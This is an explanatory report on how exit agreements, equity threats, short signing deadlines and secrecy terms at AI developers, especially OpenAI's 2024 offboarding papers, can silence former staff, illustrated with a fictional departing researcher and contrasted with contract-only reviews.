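# The gap between contract text and offboarding practice at AI developers

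## What happens when someone leaves an AI developer, and what does a contract review see?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When someone leaves one, the company usually holds an exit meeting, sends papers to sign and settles what happens to the person's shares. Employers call this offboarding. Some of the papers limit what a former employee may say in public. Since OpenAI's exit papers came to light in May 2024, people inside and outside the industry have argued over whether such limits suppress safety concerns.

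The contract's wording is the easiest part of offboarding to check, since anyone with a copy can read it. But an employee deciding whether to sign also considers what a manager tells her about her shares, how many days she has to decide, and whether she may ask a colleague for advice, none of which has to appear in the contract.

The question matters for safety because former staff are among the few people outside a developer who know how it handles risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of what the public learns about developers' practices is what the developers choose to disclose. It cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they make public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the developers do to reduce them. Many existing whistleblower protections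 centre on reports of broken laws, the report notes, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any. Someone who wants to disclose such a breach has to consider her contract and how the company will react.

### One departure, from notice to a year later

Judith, a fictional 34-year-old researcher, has spent four years testing models for dangerous abilities at a private AI developer in California. In early March she emails her manager that she will leave in two weeks. From then on she is a "leaver", a term that also covers people whom a company dismisses or lays off.

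In her last week, Judith has an exit meeting with a man from personnel. He collects her laptop, reminds her of the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined, and works through a page of talking points. Written guidance like this, together with any template messages, is called an offboarding script. When she asks about her shares, he says, perhaps without meaning anything by it, that the equity team will be in touch "once we have your paperwork".

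That evening Judith receives a link to sign a separation agreement, a contract in which the employer offers money or other benefits at departure in return for promises by the leaver. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, describes the usual form in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* as a letter or contract with numbered paragraphs on the leaving date, severance pay, benefits, references, the return of company property and the release of claims. Judith's employer offers eight weeks' salary. The payment has to be on top of what she is already owed, so holiday pay she has earned would not count.

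In return, Judith makes several promises that are easy to confuse. In the general release, she gives up legal claims against the company, such as claims of discrimination. The release alone would still let her criticise the company publicly. In the non-disparagement clause, she promises not to say negative things about the company, whether or not they are true or secret. She also renews her confidentiality promise, which covers secret information even if it is flattering. By itself, that promise would still let her give an unflattering opinion based on public facts.

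Much of this is ordinary business, and many exit documents are not meant as gags. Employers in every industry pay for releases because, as the EEOC explains, releases reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Confidentiality matters particularly at AI developers because a researcher can take a valuable training method to a rival just by remembering it. AI technologies have relatively little other intellectual property protection, and according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, companies have turned to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. Deadlines let a company that has offered money for a release find out whether it has one, and they let payroll staff close the file.

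Judith writes back to ask whether she may talk to a regulator about her testing work and whether not signing will affect her shares. Two days later, the company replies that the agreement is standard and that it cannot give legal advice. A similar reply appears in a court case that the EEOC summarises. A man with 28 years' service asked his supervisor whether an exception in his agreement meant that he could still sue over age discrimination. The supervisor consulted the legal department, then emailed that "the wording is as intended" and suggested that he see his own attorney. The employee signed and later sued. The court held the agreement unenforceable because the employer had not written it in a way he could be expected to understand. The email was not part of the contract, but it shows how little he could find out before he signed.

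Judith's agreement gives her 21 days to consider it. Her employer took the figure from a US statute on older workers. That statute requires employers who want a waiver of age discrimination claims from someone aged 40 or over to allow at least 21 days to consider it and seven more to revoke it. Judith is 34, so the rule doesn't cover her, but her employer finds it simpler to use one form for everybody. However, the covering email asks her to sign within four days, "by Friday so that we can get everything processed", and she signs on Friday.

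She is more worried about her vested equity than about the eight weeks' salary. AI developers pay a good part of their wages in equity, meaning shares or similar units that an employee earns in instalments over several years. Units already earned are called vested equity, and they can be worth far more than salary. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold much more than recent hires.

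Judith's company is still private, so she can't sell her equity on an exchange. Her main chance to sell is a tender offer, which lets holders of a private company's equity sell it on terms set by someone else. Fortune (2024) described one at OpenAI, in which the investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier. Each could sell at most $10 million worth, and they had until 24 December to decide. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority over former ones.

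The next large sale came in October 2025, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion in shares to a group of investors, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion in shares from current and former staff, according to *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press). A leaver who missed the October sale therefore waited about ten months for the next one. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion.

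A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, but not all at once. Under a lock-up, existing holders agree not to sell for a set time after the listing. At Anthropic, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, out of about 13.4 billion in existence. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the dates over the following year when further batches can be sold. The date of sale affects how much a holder receives, as the shares opened at $111.50 on the Wednesday and closed at $88.30 on the Friday, a fifth lower.

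In October, Judith's former employer announces a tender offer. Her old colleagues get their invitations on a Monday. An administrator writes to Judith that her eligibility is "under review", and her invitation arrives eleven days later without explanation.

In January Judith talks on a podcast about how slowly her team's test results used to reach senior management. Three weeks later a law firm sends her a demand letter alleging that she breached her agreement and threatening legal action unless she takes the recording down and makes no further comment. She cannot tell whether the firm would really sue. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director whom Meta has fought over her memoir, described living with that sort of doubt in an essay: "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its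 Dark Secrets*). By March, a year after her resignation, Judith has turned down two invitations to speak.

### What the reviewer reads

In a contract review, someone collects a company's agreements and reads each clause against a list of criteria. The reviewer checks whether there is a non-disparagement clause and whether it expires, whether the signer remains free to report to a regulator, and whether confidentiality covers only trade secrets or also the existence of the agreement. The reviewer also checks how many days the leaver has to decide whether to sign, and whether the payment is more than the company already owes them. This is useful because the text stays the same from one reading to the next, a second reviewer can check the first, and a company's lawyers would rely on this wording in court.

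A reviewer who applied the method to Judith's case would find the non-disparagement clause and credit the company with a generous 21 days, but the method does not cover most of what happened to her.

| Step | In the clauses | Not in the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Exit meeting | Nothing | The remark linking her shares to her paperwork |
| Questions and replies | Perhaps a line advising her to see a lawyer | The reply that answered neither question |
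| Deadline | 21 days | The covering email that asked for a signature by Friday |
| Equity | Vesting terms, usually in a separate plan document | The "under review" message and the eleven days' delay |
| The year after | The promises that the law firm cites | The letter, and whether other leavers received one |

A reviewer who asks only for "the exit papers" could also miss a contract that matters, because not every promise that binds a former employee dates from her departure. Wilkins writes that Wynn-Williams signed her non-disparagement contract when she joined Facebook. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports Meta's argument that she agreed to settle such disputes through arbitration, before a private tribunal, when she accepted a $780,000 payout. The two accounts may concern different promises, or they may disagree.

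### Design and operation

Financial auditors use the word "control" for a rule or procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, and they have long tested a control's design separately from its operation. *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines both tests. To test design, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor asks whether staff do carry it out that way and have the necessary authority and competence. The standard concerns financial reporting, but the distinction applies to exit meetings with little adjustment.

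Judith's 21 days, for example, are meant to give leavers time to think and to find a lawyer. The rule is well designed, since three weeks is probably enough for both. To test how it operates, an auditor might take the last 25 departures and compare the date each person received the papers, any date named in the covering message, and the date of signature. If 20 of the 25 messages named a day in the same week the papers arrived, and most people signed by that day, the control is failing even though the clause is sound. Quick signatures alone would be weaker evidence, because some people just want the money.

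The second half of the operation test, on authority and competence, is easy to overlook but fits offboarding rather well. The man who answered Judith's question about her shares may have been neither a lawyer nor an equity administrator, and he should not have answered it.

PCAOB also describes the walkthrough, in which an auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning them at important points. Here, the auditor would follow one departure from the resignation email to the last entry in the equity records. An auditor who did that for Judith would find the Friday email within the hour. One such message among fifty would not necessarily mean that the control is ineffective, since the standard allows for some deviation. But asking the personnel manager whether leavers get their 21 days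 would not be enough to show whether the control works.

A contract review tests the design of offboarding controls, but only partly, because many of the controls that protect a person leaving are in internal policies and scripts that she never sees.

### A gap in two directions

Offboarding practice can be harsher or milder than the contract. In Judith's case it was harsher, since the contract gave her three weeks and the company's messages gave her four days. Practice is also harsher when an agreement contains only a general release, which looks harmless, but a manager lets the departing employee believe that her vested equity depends on keeping quiet, and that company will still pass a contract review.

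A contract can also be harsher than the company's practice. Some London employees of Google DeepMind have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Employees want the clause removed from existing contracts too, because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure where they stand. The Post relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, which is enough to show that the clause exists but not how many people it binds.

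A reviewer would rightly flag the clause but could not tell from the text whether Google has ever used it. The terms have also changed, so a reviewer who asked Google for its current template might find nothing to object to, while people who joined a few years earlier still work under the old wording.

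## What did people leaving OpenAI face before May 2024?

Outsiders know more about offboarding at OpenAI than at any other AI developer because former employees leaked the paperwork. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May, Piper (2024) reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Five days later, Piper published a second report in Vox, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. These included the exit agreement, the founding papers of the company that holds staff equity, and emails to departing employees who had asked for more time.

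### From joining to leaving

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units of a holding company called Aestas. The documents that came with the units required anyone who left to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. Few recruits had reason to dwell on this, since most people leave a job with no legal claims to give up. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019.

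When an employee resigned, the company sent a letter repeating the 60-day rule, then a document to sign. The document, titled "General Release", released claims, but it also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a promise to keep the terms secret. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign before the documents expired.

In spring 2024, one departing employee asked for another week to read the exit documents. A representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

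OpenAI's letter allowed people 60 days to sign. If the papers arrived at about the time each person left, one departing employee wanted to sign after roughly 14 days and another after roughly 21.

Most leavers gave in, according to Vox. The company told one leaver that it could cancel his units. After he declined to sign the first agreement and took legal advice, the company warned instead, in new papers, that a leaver with vested units who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but, like Judith, would have almost no other way to sell them.

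CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes the same warning from an exit agreement CNBC had seen. The paperwork also required anyone selling to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". The two newsrooms may have got the wording from the same person, so the second report confirms that the threat existed but doesn't show how many departing employees received it.

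Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign the papers. He had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum by quitting without signing. Because he had not made the promise of secrecy that came with the papers, he was freer than his former colleagues to talk about them.

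### What each document would have told a reviewer

Someone who reviewed only the equity papers from the start of the job would have learned that keeping vested units depended on signing a release. That condition alone was worth questioning. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity is "egregious and unusual". But the papers did not mention criticism of the company, so the reviewer would probably have expected an ordinary release.

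A reviewer would have learned little more from the separation letter from OpenAI (2024). Most of it deals with key cards, laptops, expenses and health insurance. One sentence requires people with vested units to sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep those units, and cites the section of the equity grant that contains the rule. A reviewer could have followed that reference to the grant, but would again have found no sign of a non-disparagement clause.

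Under paragraph 1 of OpenAI's exit agreement, a person who signs receives the right to keep units that have already vested, whereas Judith's fictional employer offered her eight weeks' salary. Paragraph 14 forbids "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, if the speaker makes them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and it sets no end date. Piper summarised this as a ban on all criticism. The wording is a little narrower than that, though someone with millions of dollars at stake might not want to test the difference. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI can recover the equity and its legal costs from a person who breaches the agreement.

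Paragraph 11 also refers to a "non-competition" obligation, although none of the numbered paragraphs contains one. The reference may be left over from another template. Departing employees without a lawyer could still have concluded that they had promised not to join a competitor.

Under the secrecy promise in paragraph 10, a signer may discuss the terms only with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and is liable if any of them passes the terms on. Two departing colleagues therefore could not compare agreements once they had signed. Piper wrote that a signer would breach the agreement even by acknowledging it. The paragraph covers "the terms and monetary settlement amount" and does not mention the agreement's existence, but a former employee who explained that she was not allowed to criticise OpenAI would have been disclosing a term. The wording may also have varied,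 since Vox published three versions of the offboarding documents.

The seven-day limit is also in the contract, where paragraph 24 makes the agreement void if the employee doesn't sign in time. The agreement releases age discrimination claims, but paragraph 24 makes no exception for departing employees covered by the 21-day rule. Unless OpenAI used a different form for older staff, a reviewer could have flagged the deadline without seeing any emails.

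Some paragraphs would have reassured the reviewer. Paragraph 5 lets the signer give information to any state or federal agency, and paragraph 14 preserves employees' right to act together over working conditions. In paragraph 9 the signer confirms that she acted voluntarily, without undue influence, and either had a lawyer or chose not to have one. In paragraph 16 she confirms that she did not rely on any statement outside the agreement. The emails put both confirmations in doubt. Someone who signed because a company representative had warned her about her equity would also have declared that the warning did not influence her.

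The holding company's founding document, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dates from 10 April 2023 and shows how much control the company had over equity:

- Under section 7.5(c), the units of a departing member who does not deliver a general release within 60 days fall to zero. The release must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".
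- Under section 7.5(d), the company can also cancel the units of some people whom it removes as members.
- Section 7.8(g) lets it buy out a former member at "Fair Market Value" whenever it likes.
- Section 7.9 lets the manager of the holding company decide who may take part in a tender offer.

Vox described one of these powers as covering any employee OpenAI dismisses, but section 7.5(d) is narrower. It applies, for example, when the company has "cause" to remove someone, or decides in good faith that the person's continued membership would materially harm its interests. That still gives the company wide discretion, and a critic could reasonably wonder whether a damaging interview would count.

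A reviewer who read only this agreement would have known that OpenAI could cancel vested units and exclude people from sales, but not what OpenAI put in the release. The phrase about "form and substance" was a good reason to ask what the release contained, because it let the company add terms that people do not expect in a release.

The emails alone show that the company refused extra time and mentioned equity when it refused, but not what the leavers were being pressed to promise. Two emails are also weak evidence of how often this happened. The remark that the warning was "true for everyone" suggests a standard practice, but the representative may have just been trying to make it sound routine.

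A thorough reviewer who read all the documents would have discovered most of the threat, because they showed that vested equity depended on signing, that the signer accepted a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and that the offer lapsed after a week. OpenAI is therefore a poor example of harsh conduct under harmless contracts. The most misleading term was "general release", which meant a waiver of claims in the equity papers and a much longer set of promises in the exit agreement. A reviewer who read the equity papers and assumed the exit agreement was standard would have missed the problem.

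The emails show how staff used the deadline. Nobody could tell from paragraph 24 whether the company would grant an extension to someone who asked politely. The change of threat is even harder to detect, because both versions were in writing and each would have looked like the standard form. A reader has to compare the successive documents sent to the same person to see that OpenAI replaced one threat with another after he took advice.

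### What OpenAI said, and who had signed

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat. After the first report, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

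Kokotajlo's case does not clearly contradict that statement. He believed that he had given up his equity, and the papers gave him good reason to, but OpenAI's position implies that he kept it. A threat can affect a decision even if the company never intends to act on it. OpenAI's later assurance came too late to affect the decisions of leavers who had signed to protect their units.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Kwon wrote to staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, which would be roughly mid-April, and that the delay was his responsibility. OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, after both Vox reports.

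The signatures make these accounts harder to accept, more for some people than others. Altman signed the Aestas agreement in three places, and Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. But the release provision is on page 51 of a dense legal text, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. His signature proves that he had the opportunity to know and was formally responsible.

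Kwon's position is weaker because his name is on the separation letter, alongside that of Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of personnel. The letter is short, and its sentence about equity is in plain English. The name on the exit agreement is that of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the Aestas documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly. In its reply, Kwon apologized for the distress caused and promised to do better.

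An auditor could find a serious failure of control without settling what Altman knew, because either senior people knowingly approved the terms or nobody with authority was checking the papers the company sent out in their names.

### The reversal of May and June 2024

OpenAI promised former employees in a letter that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. According to CNBC, the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms that people had accepted. It said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

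OpenAI released former staff from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. The ordinary reason for this exception is that a company cannot fairly cancel one half of a bargain and leave the other person bound or exposed. But people with the standing to negotiate are more likely to have mutual clauses, so the exception may have covered some of the best-informed leavers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release applied to "a majority" of past employees, but OpenAI did not give a number.

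The letter also didn't mention exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI had threatened after a departing employee pushed back. In late May, one former employee wrote to ask the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, in what circumstances it would do so, and whether it would force anyone to sell. He had not received a reply when CNBC reported on his questions on 11 June, though OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

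Former OpenAI employees told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document stating that the units' fair market value was $0. Some wondered whether the company could take the units for nothing if it could buy them out at fair market value. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

CNBC's documents also showed that OpenAI had already treated former staff differently in practice. In the three tender rounds it had held since 2021, former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of those rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million worth, compared with $10 million for current employees. People who had joined competitors sold in separate transactions outside the tender.

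OpenAI wrote that separate rounds for leavers avoided delays for current staff. It also wrote that sellers in a shared tender had to receive the same sensitive financial information, which it did not want rivals to see. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over such sales. A spokesperson for OpenAI said that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed when they left. That statement covers the price, but not who was eligible or how much they could sell.

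Within two weeks OpenAI changed its rules. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document in which the company set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors join the official tenders, and promised not to enforce the forced buyout. Current employees kept their priority in oversubscribed sales. The document did not settle whether former employees could join "donation rounds", in which staff give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

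These changes removed much of the financial pressure. CNBC did not mention an explicit promise to people who refuse to sign exit papers, although equal limits for "all sellers" would seem to include them. The new rules were in use by December 2024, and Fortune linked the looser terms of that month's sale to the earlier criticism.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some insiders thought the reversal did not go far enough. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better whistleblower protection, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Kokotajlo was among those who spoke publicly for the campaign.

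That month one or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Their follow-up letter to the SEC's chair, sent on 1 July, became public on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release about the complaint, alleges that OpenAI's contracts block employees from taking safety concerns to federal regulators.

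The leaked exit agreement only partly supports this. Paragraph 5 expressly allows a signer to give information to an agency. However, the same paragraph waives any money she might recover if an agency pursues a claim on her behalf, and paragraph 12 forbids her to disclose confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. A former employee with test results to report might well have been unsure which paragraph applied. The whistleblowers may also have relied on other contracts. Grassley (2024), a US senator's letter to Altman about the complaint, refers to employment and severance agreements as well as exit terms.

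Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quotes the request for an investigation into "prior NDAs", so the complaint was at least partly about terms that OpenAI had already promised to abandon. A lawyer for the whistleblowers told The Washington Post (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*) that the SEC had responded. The newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public.

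Grassley asked OpenAI on 1 August whether it had removed the restrictive provisions and, if so, for copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how the company had responded. The answers to the second question would show how OpenAI applied its confidentiality terms when someone wanted to report something.

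### OpenAI's exit terms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's current exit agreement does not appear to be public. Outsiders know about the company's current practice only from promises made in 2024 and from what former employees have done since.

Some former employees have criticised OpenAI openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2025). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 have also spoken out. This public criticism fits with the company having dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. It is weaker evidence about people with mutual clauses or individually negotiated terms, who may be silent for reasons outsiders cannot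 see.

Former staff have also been able to sell their shares. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described plans to include them in the October 2025 sale, and they took part again in the August 2026 buyback. The totals do not show whether OpenAI left anyone out, or whether people who had refused to sign anything sold on the same terms as the rest.

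A former employee who wants to sell equity privately between tender offers needs OpenAI's written consent. On its page about unauthorised equity transactions, OpenAI applies this requirement to anyone who transfers its equity, directly or indirectly, and treats transfers without consent as void. Private companies commonly restrict transfers, and the page is mainly a warning about firms that market unapproved deals.

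## How do short deadlines, equity warnings and secrecy affect what leavers sign?

A leaver can judge exit papers fairly calmly if she has a month to think, no worries about her shares and a former colleague to ask. An employer can take away any of these advantages, deliberately or by accident, without changing the promises in the contract. The records may not make clear whether it acted deliberately.

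### Deadlines

Judith, the fictional researcher, gets her agreement on a Monday evening, with a request to sign by Friday. On Tuesday she can ask friends for the names of employment lawyers. Before advising her, a firm will normally check whether it already acts for her employer, and a large AI developer may use many firms. If she finds a lawyer who is free on Thursday, she has one day left to act on the advice. She also needs a tax adviser, because most of her wealth is in shares and the tax may depend on when she sells them. Negotiating takes longer still, because she has to wait for the company to reply. It took two days to respond to her two questions about regulators and equity, and gave no real answer.

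The deadline also puts pressure on Judith to make up her mind, because she believes she will lose eight weeks' salary if she is still undecided on Friday. If the offer had no end date, she would still have it next week. People under this pressure tend to settle the terms they can value quickly, such as the payment, and leave the rest as the company drafted it. Few could work out in four days how much being able to criticise a former employer will matter to them in three years.

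US law sets minimum periods for some leavers. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 gives employees at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age discrimination claims, a rule Judith's employer adopted in its standard form. According to the EEOC's guide to waivers, the 21 days become 45 if the employer makes the offer to a group, as in a layoff, and neither side can shorten the seven days for revoking a signature.

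California Government Code *§ 12964.5*, last amended in 2021, requires an employer that offers a separation agreement to tell the employee, whatever her age, that she has a right to consult a lawyer. The employer must also give her a reasonable time to do so, of at least five business days.

| Rule | Minimum time | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, individual departure | 21 days to consider, 7 to revoke | People under 40; people whose agreement does not waive age claims; staff of employers with fewer than 20 employees |
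| Federal, group departure | 45 days to consider, 7 to revoke | The same people |
| California | 5 business days to consult a lawyer, with no period to revoke | People employed in other states or countries; people negotiating a settlement of a discrimination or similar claim that they have already filed, even through the employer's own complaints process |

AALRR's *California's SB 331 New Restrictions on Employee Separation Agreements*, a law firm's note, confirms that the Californian rule covers employees under 40, including Judith. But the note gives the minimum period as five days, while the statute requires five business days. For papers that arrive on a Thursday, the statutory period ends the following Thursday rather than the following Tuesday.

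Judith had four business days to sign. Her employer would reply that she chose to sign early, which the Code allows if the choice is knowing and voluntary. The employer may not induce that choice by fraud or misrepresentation, by threatening to withdraw or alter the offer before the time is up, or by offering early signers different terms. The Friday email did none of this openly, but a lawyer might still argue that it misrepresented the deadline, since the contract gave her 21 days.

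An employer can obey these rules and still rush people. Seven calendar days usually include five business days, so a limit like OpenAI's would normally meet California's requirement. The federal rule gives people more time, but an employer who breaks it mainly risks losing the waiver of age claims. A 45-year-old who signed under a seven-day limit might be free to sue for age discrimination but still be bound not to criticise the company.

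Signing software usually logs when the papers went out and when the recipient signed, so deadlines are well documented. An auditor can learn more from how the company answered requests for extra time. A company that chose its deadline for convenience will usually agree to another week, because the delay does it little harm. A refusal, like the one OpenAI sent a departing employee in 2024, therefore needs explaining.

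Sometimes there is an administrative reason for a short deadline, such as a payroll date or a share sale whose organiser needs a final list of sellers. But federal law already requires a US developer that asks older staff to waive age claims to keep their offers open for 21 days. Its payroll system can evidently handle that wait, which makes it harder to argue that the paperwork is urgent. If a 34-year-old gets five days and a 41-year-old on the same team gets 21, the company is giving each of them the legal minimum, and administrative need doesn't explain the difference.

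### Equity warnings

Suppose a leaver has $2 million of vested equity, and a manager's remark makes her think there is a 5% chance that she will lose it if she doesn't sign. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Her expected loss from refusing is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it:

$2,000,000 × 0.05 = $100,000

The company also offers her $50,000 in severance. Before the remark, she would have refused to sign if she valued her freedom to speak at more than $50,000. Now she will refuse only if she values it at more than $150,000. If she values it at $100,000, she will therefore sign because of a threat that she thinks is 95% likely to be empty.

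The calculation probably understates the pressure, because it treats a small chance of losing nearly everything as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000. Most people would disagree. Economists often assume instead that losing half of what one owns hurts equally at any level of wealth, which they call logarithmic utility. If the leaver has another $200,000 in savings, she faces a 95% chance of keeping $2.2 million and a 5% chance of being left with $200,000. On the economists' assumption, the certain sum that she would find equally attractive is, in millions of dollars:

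2.2^0.95 × 0.2^0.05 ≈ 1.951

She would therefore give up about $249,000 to be rid of the risk, roughly two and a half times the expected loss.

A threat to cancel equity can get a leaver to sign even if the company never cancels any, because her decision depends on what she believes when she signs. If everyone signs, the company never has to choose between backing down and carrying out the threat, which might bring a lawsuit. A record of no cancellations, which was OpenAI's main defence, would look the same whether there had been no threat or the threat had worked on everyone. It therefore helps to know how many leavers refused to sign. The record would be reassuring if thirty had refused and all kept their shares, but an auditor could learn almost nothing from it if nobody had refused.

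A vague sentence in an exit meeting can put as much pressure on a leaver as a contract clause. If she has $2 million at stake and either one makes her think there is a 5% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $100,000. Experiments with unenforceable terms also suggest that what people believe about a term matters more than whether it is legally binding. The vague sentence may even be harder to deal with. A lawyer can read a clause, explain when it applies and perhaps advise that a court would not enforce it. If that advice cut her estimate to 1%, her expected loss would fall to $20,000, which would justify hiring the lawyer at almost any hourly rate. A lawyer can do much less with "once we have your paperwork", because only the speaker knows what he meant, and he may not have thought about it.

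The only record of a spoken warning may be the listener's memory or a message she sent to a friend. Written warnings remain in scripts, emails and drafts of the exit papers. Equity records can also show whether people who refused to sign waited longer for invitations to sell.

Many remarks about equity and paperwork are true and helpful. An administrator needs a current address and tax forms before processing a sale. Employees with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, often have only about three months after leaving to use them, so a manager should mention the deadline. A helpful warning tells the leaver what the equity plan already requires and by when. A warning becomes coercive when she has to make a new promise to keep what she has earned, or when the company lets her think she must.

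Leavers also lose equity that they have not yet earned, and this ordinary loss is easy to mistake for a penalty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in a post on X in September 2026. In *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon had worked there for four months. By his account, staff had to stay for six months before their shares vested, so he left with none. According to the headline, he gave up his equity. He did sacrifice something, since his first shares would have vested two months later, but he lost them because he left before the vesting date. Signing a promise to keep quiet would not normally have brought them back.

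After leaving, Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Ordinary vesting can still delay criticism, because it gives an unhappy employee a reason to stay and say little until the next vesting date, but that pressure ends when the employee leaves. Mills points out that researchers who quit other companies over safety, particularly Google, resigned after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

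Coxon's older shares are a better example of equity that a critic might worry about. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his posts accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither outlet reports that OpenAI threatened his shares. If he had feared exclusion from the next sale, he would have faced the same calculation as the leaver with $2 million. The Fortune article makes clear that he divided three years between the two companies, although its headline gives him all three at Anthropic, long enough to have vested shares there.

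| What the leaver stands to lose | What causes the loss | Can she avoid it by promising silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Leaving before the vesting date | Not normally |
| Vested stock options | Missing a date set in the option plan | No |
| Vested shares | Refusing to sign the exit papers, or breaking them later | Yes, if the papers contain such a promise |
| A chance to sell vested shares | A decision by the company | She may think so, even if nobody has said it |

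### Secrecy among colleagues

Judith wants to ask someone whether the company really lets people keep their shares if they refuse to sign. Current colleagues have probably never seen the exit papers. Former colleagues who signed may have promised not to discuss them. Former colleagues who refused are free to answer, but if the pressure works there will be few of them, and she may not know who they are.

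One such conversation could outweigh everything else she has heard. If her 5% doubt is about whether the company cancels the shares of everyone who refuses, hearing from a single person who refused and kept her shares would reduce it almost to zero. If leavers never hear from such a person, a false warning can pass from one to the next for years. Nobody at the company has to plan this, because the man from personnel may have heard the warning from his predecessor and believe it himself.

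Leavers who can't compare terms also don't find out what they could have asked for. A company might tell everyone that the form is standard but remove the non-disparagement clause for anyone who objects. People who are confident or have good lawyers would then leave on better terms than the rest. Current staff who don't know the exit terms can't consider them when deciding whether to stay, or press for better ones.

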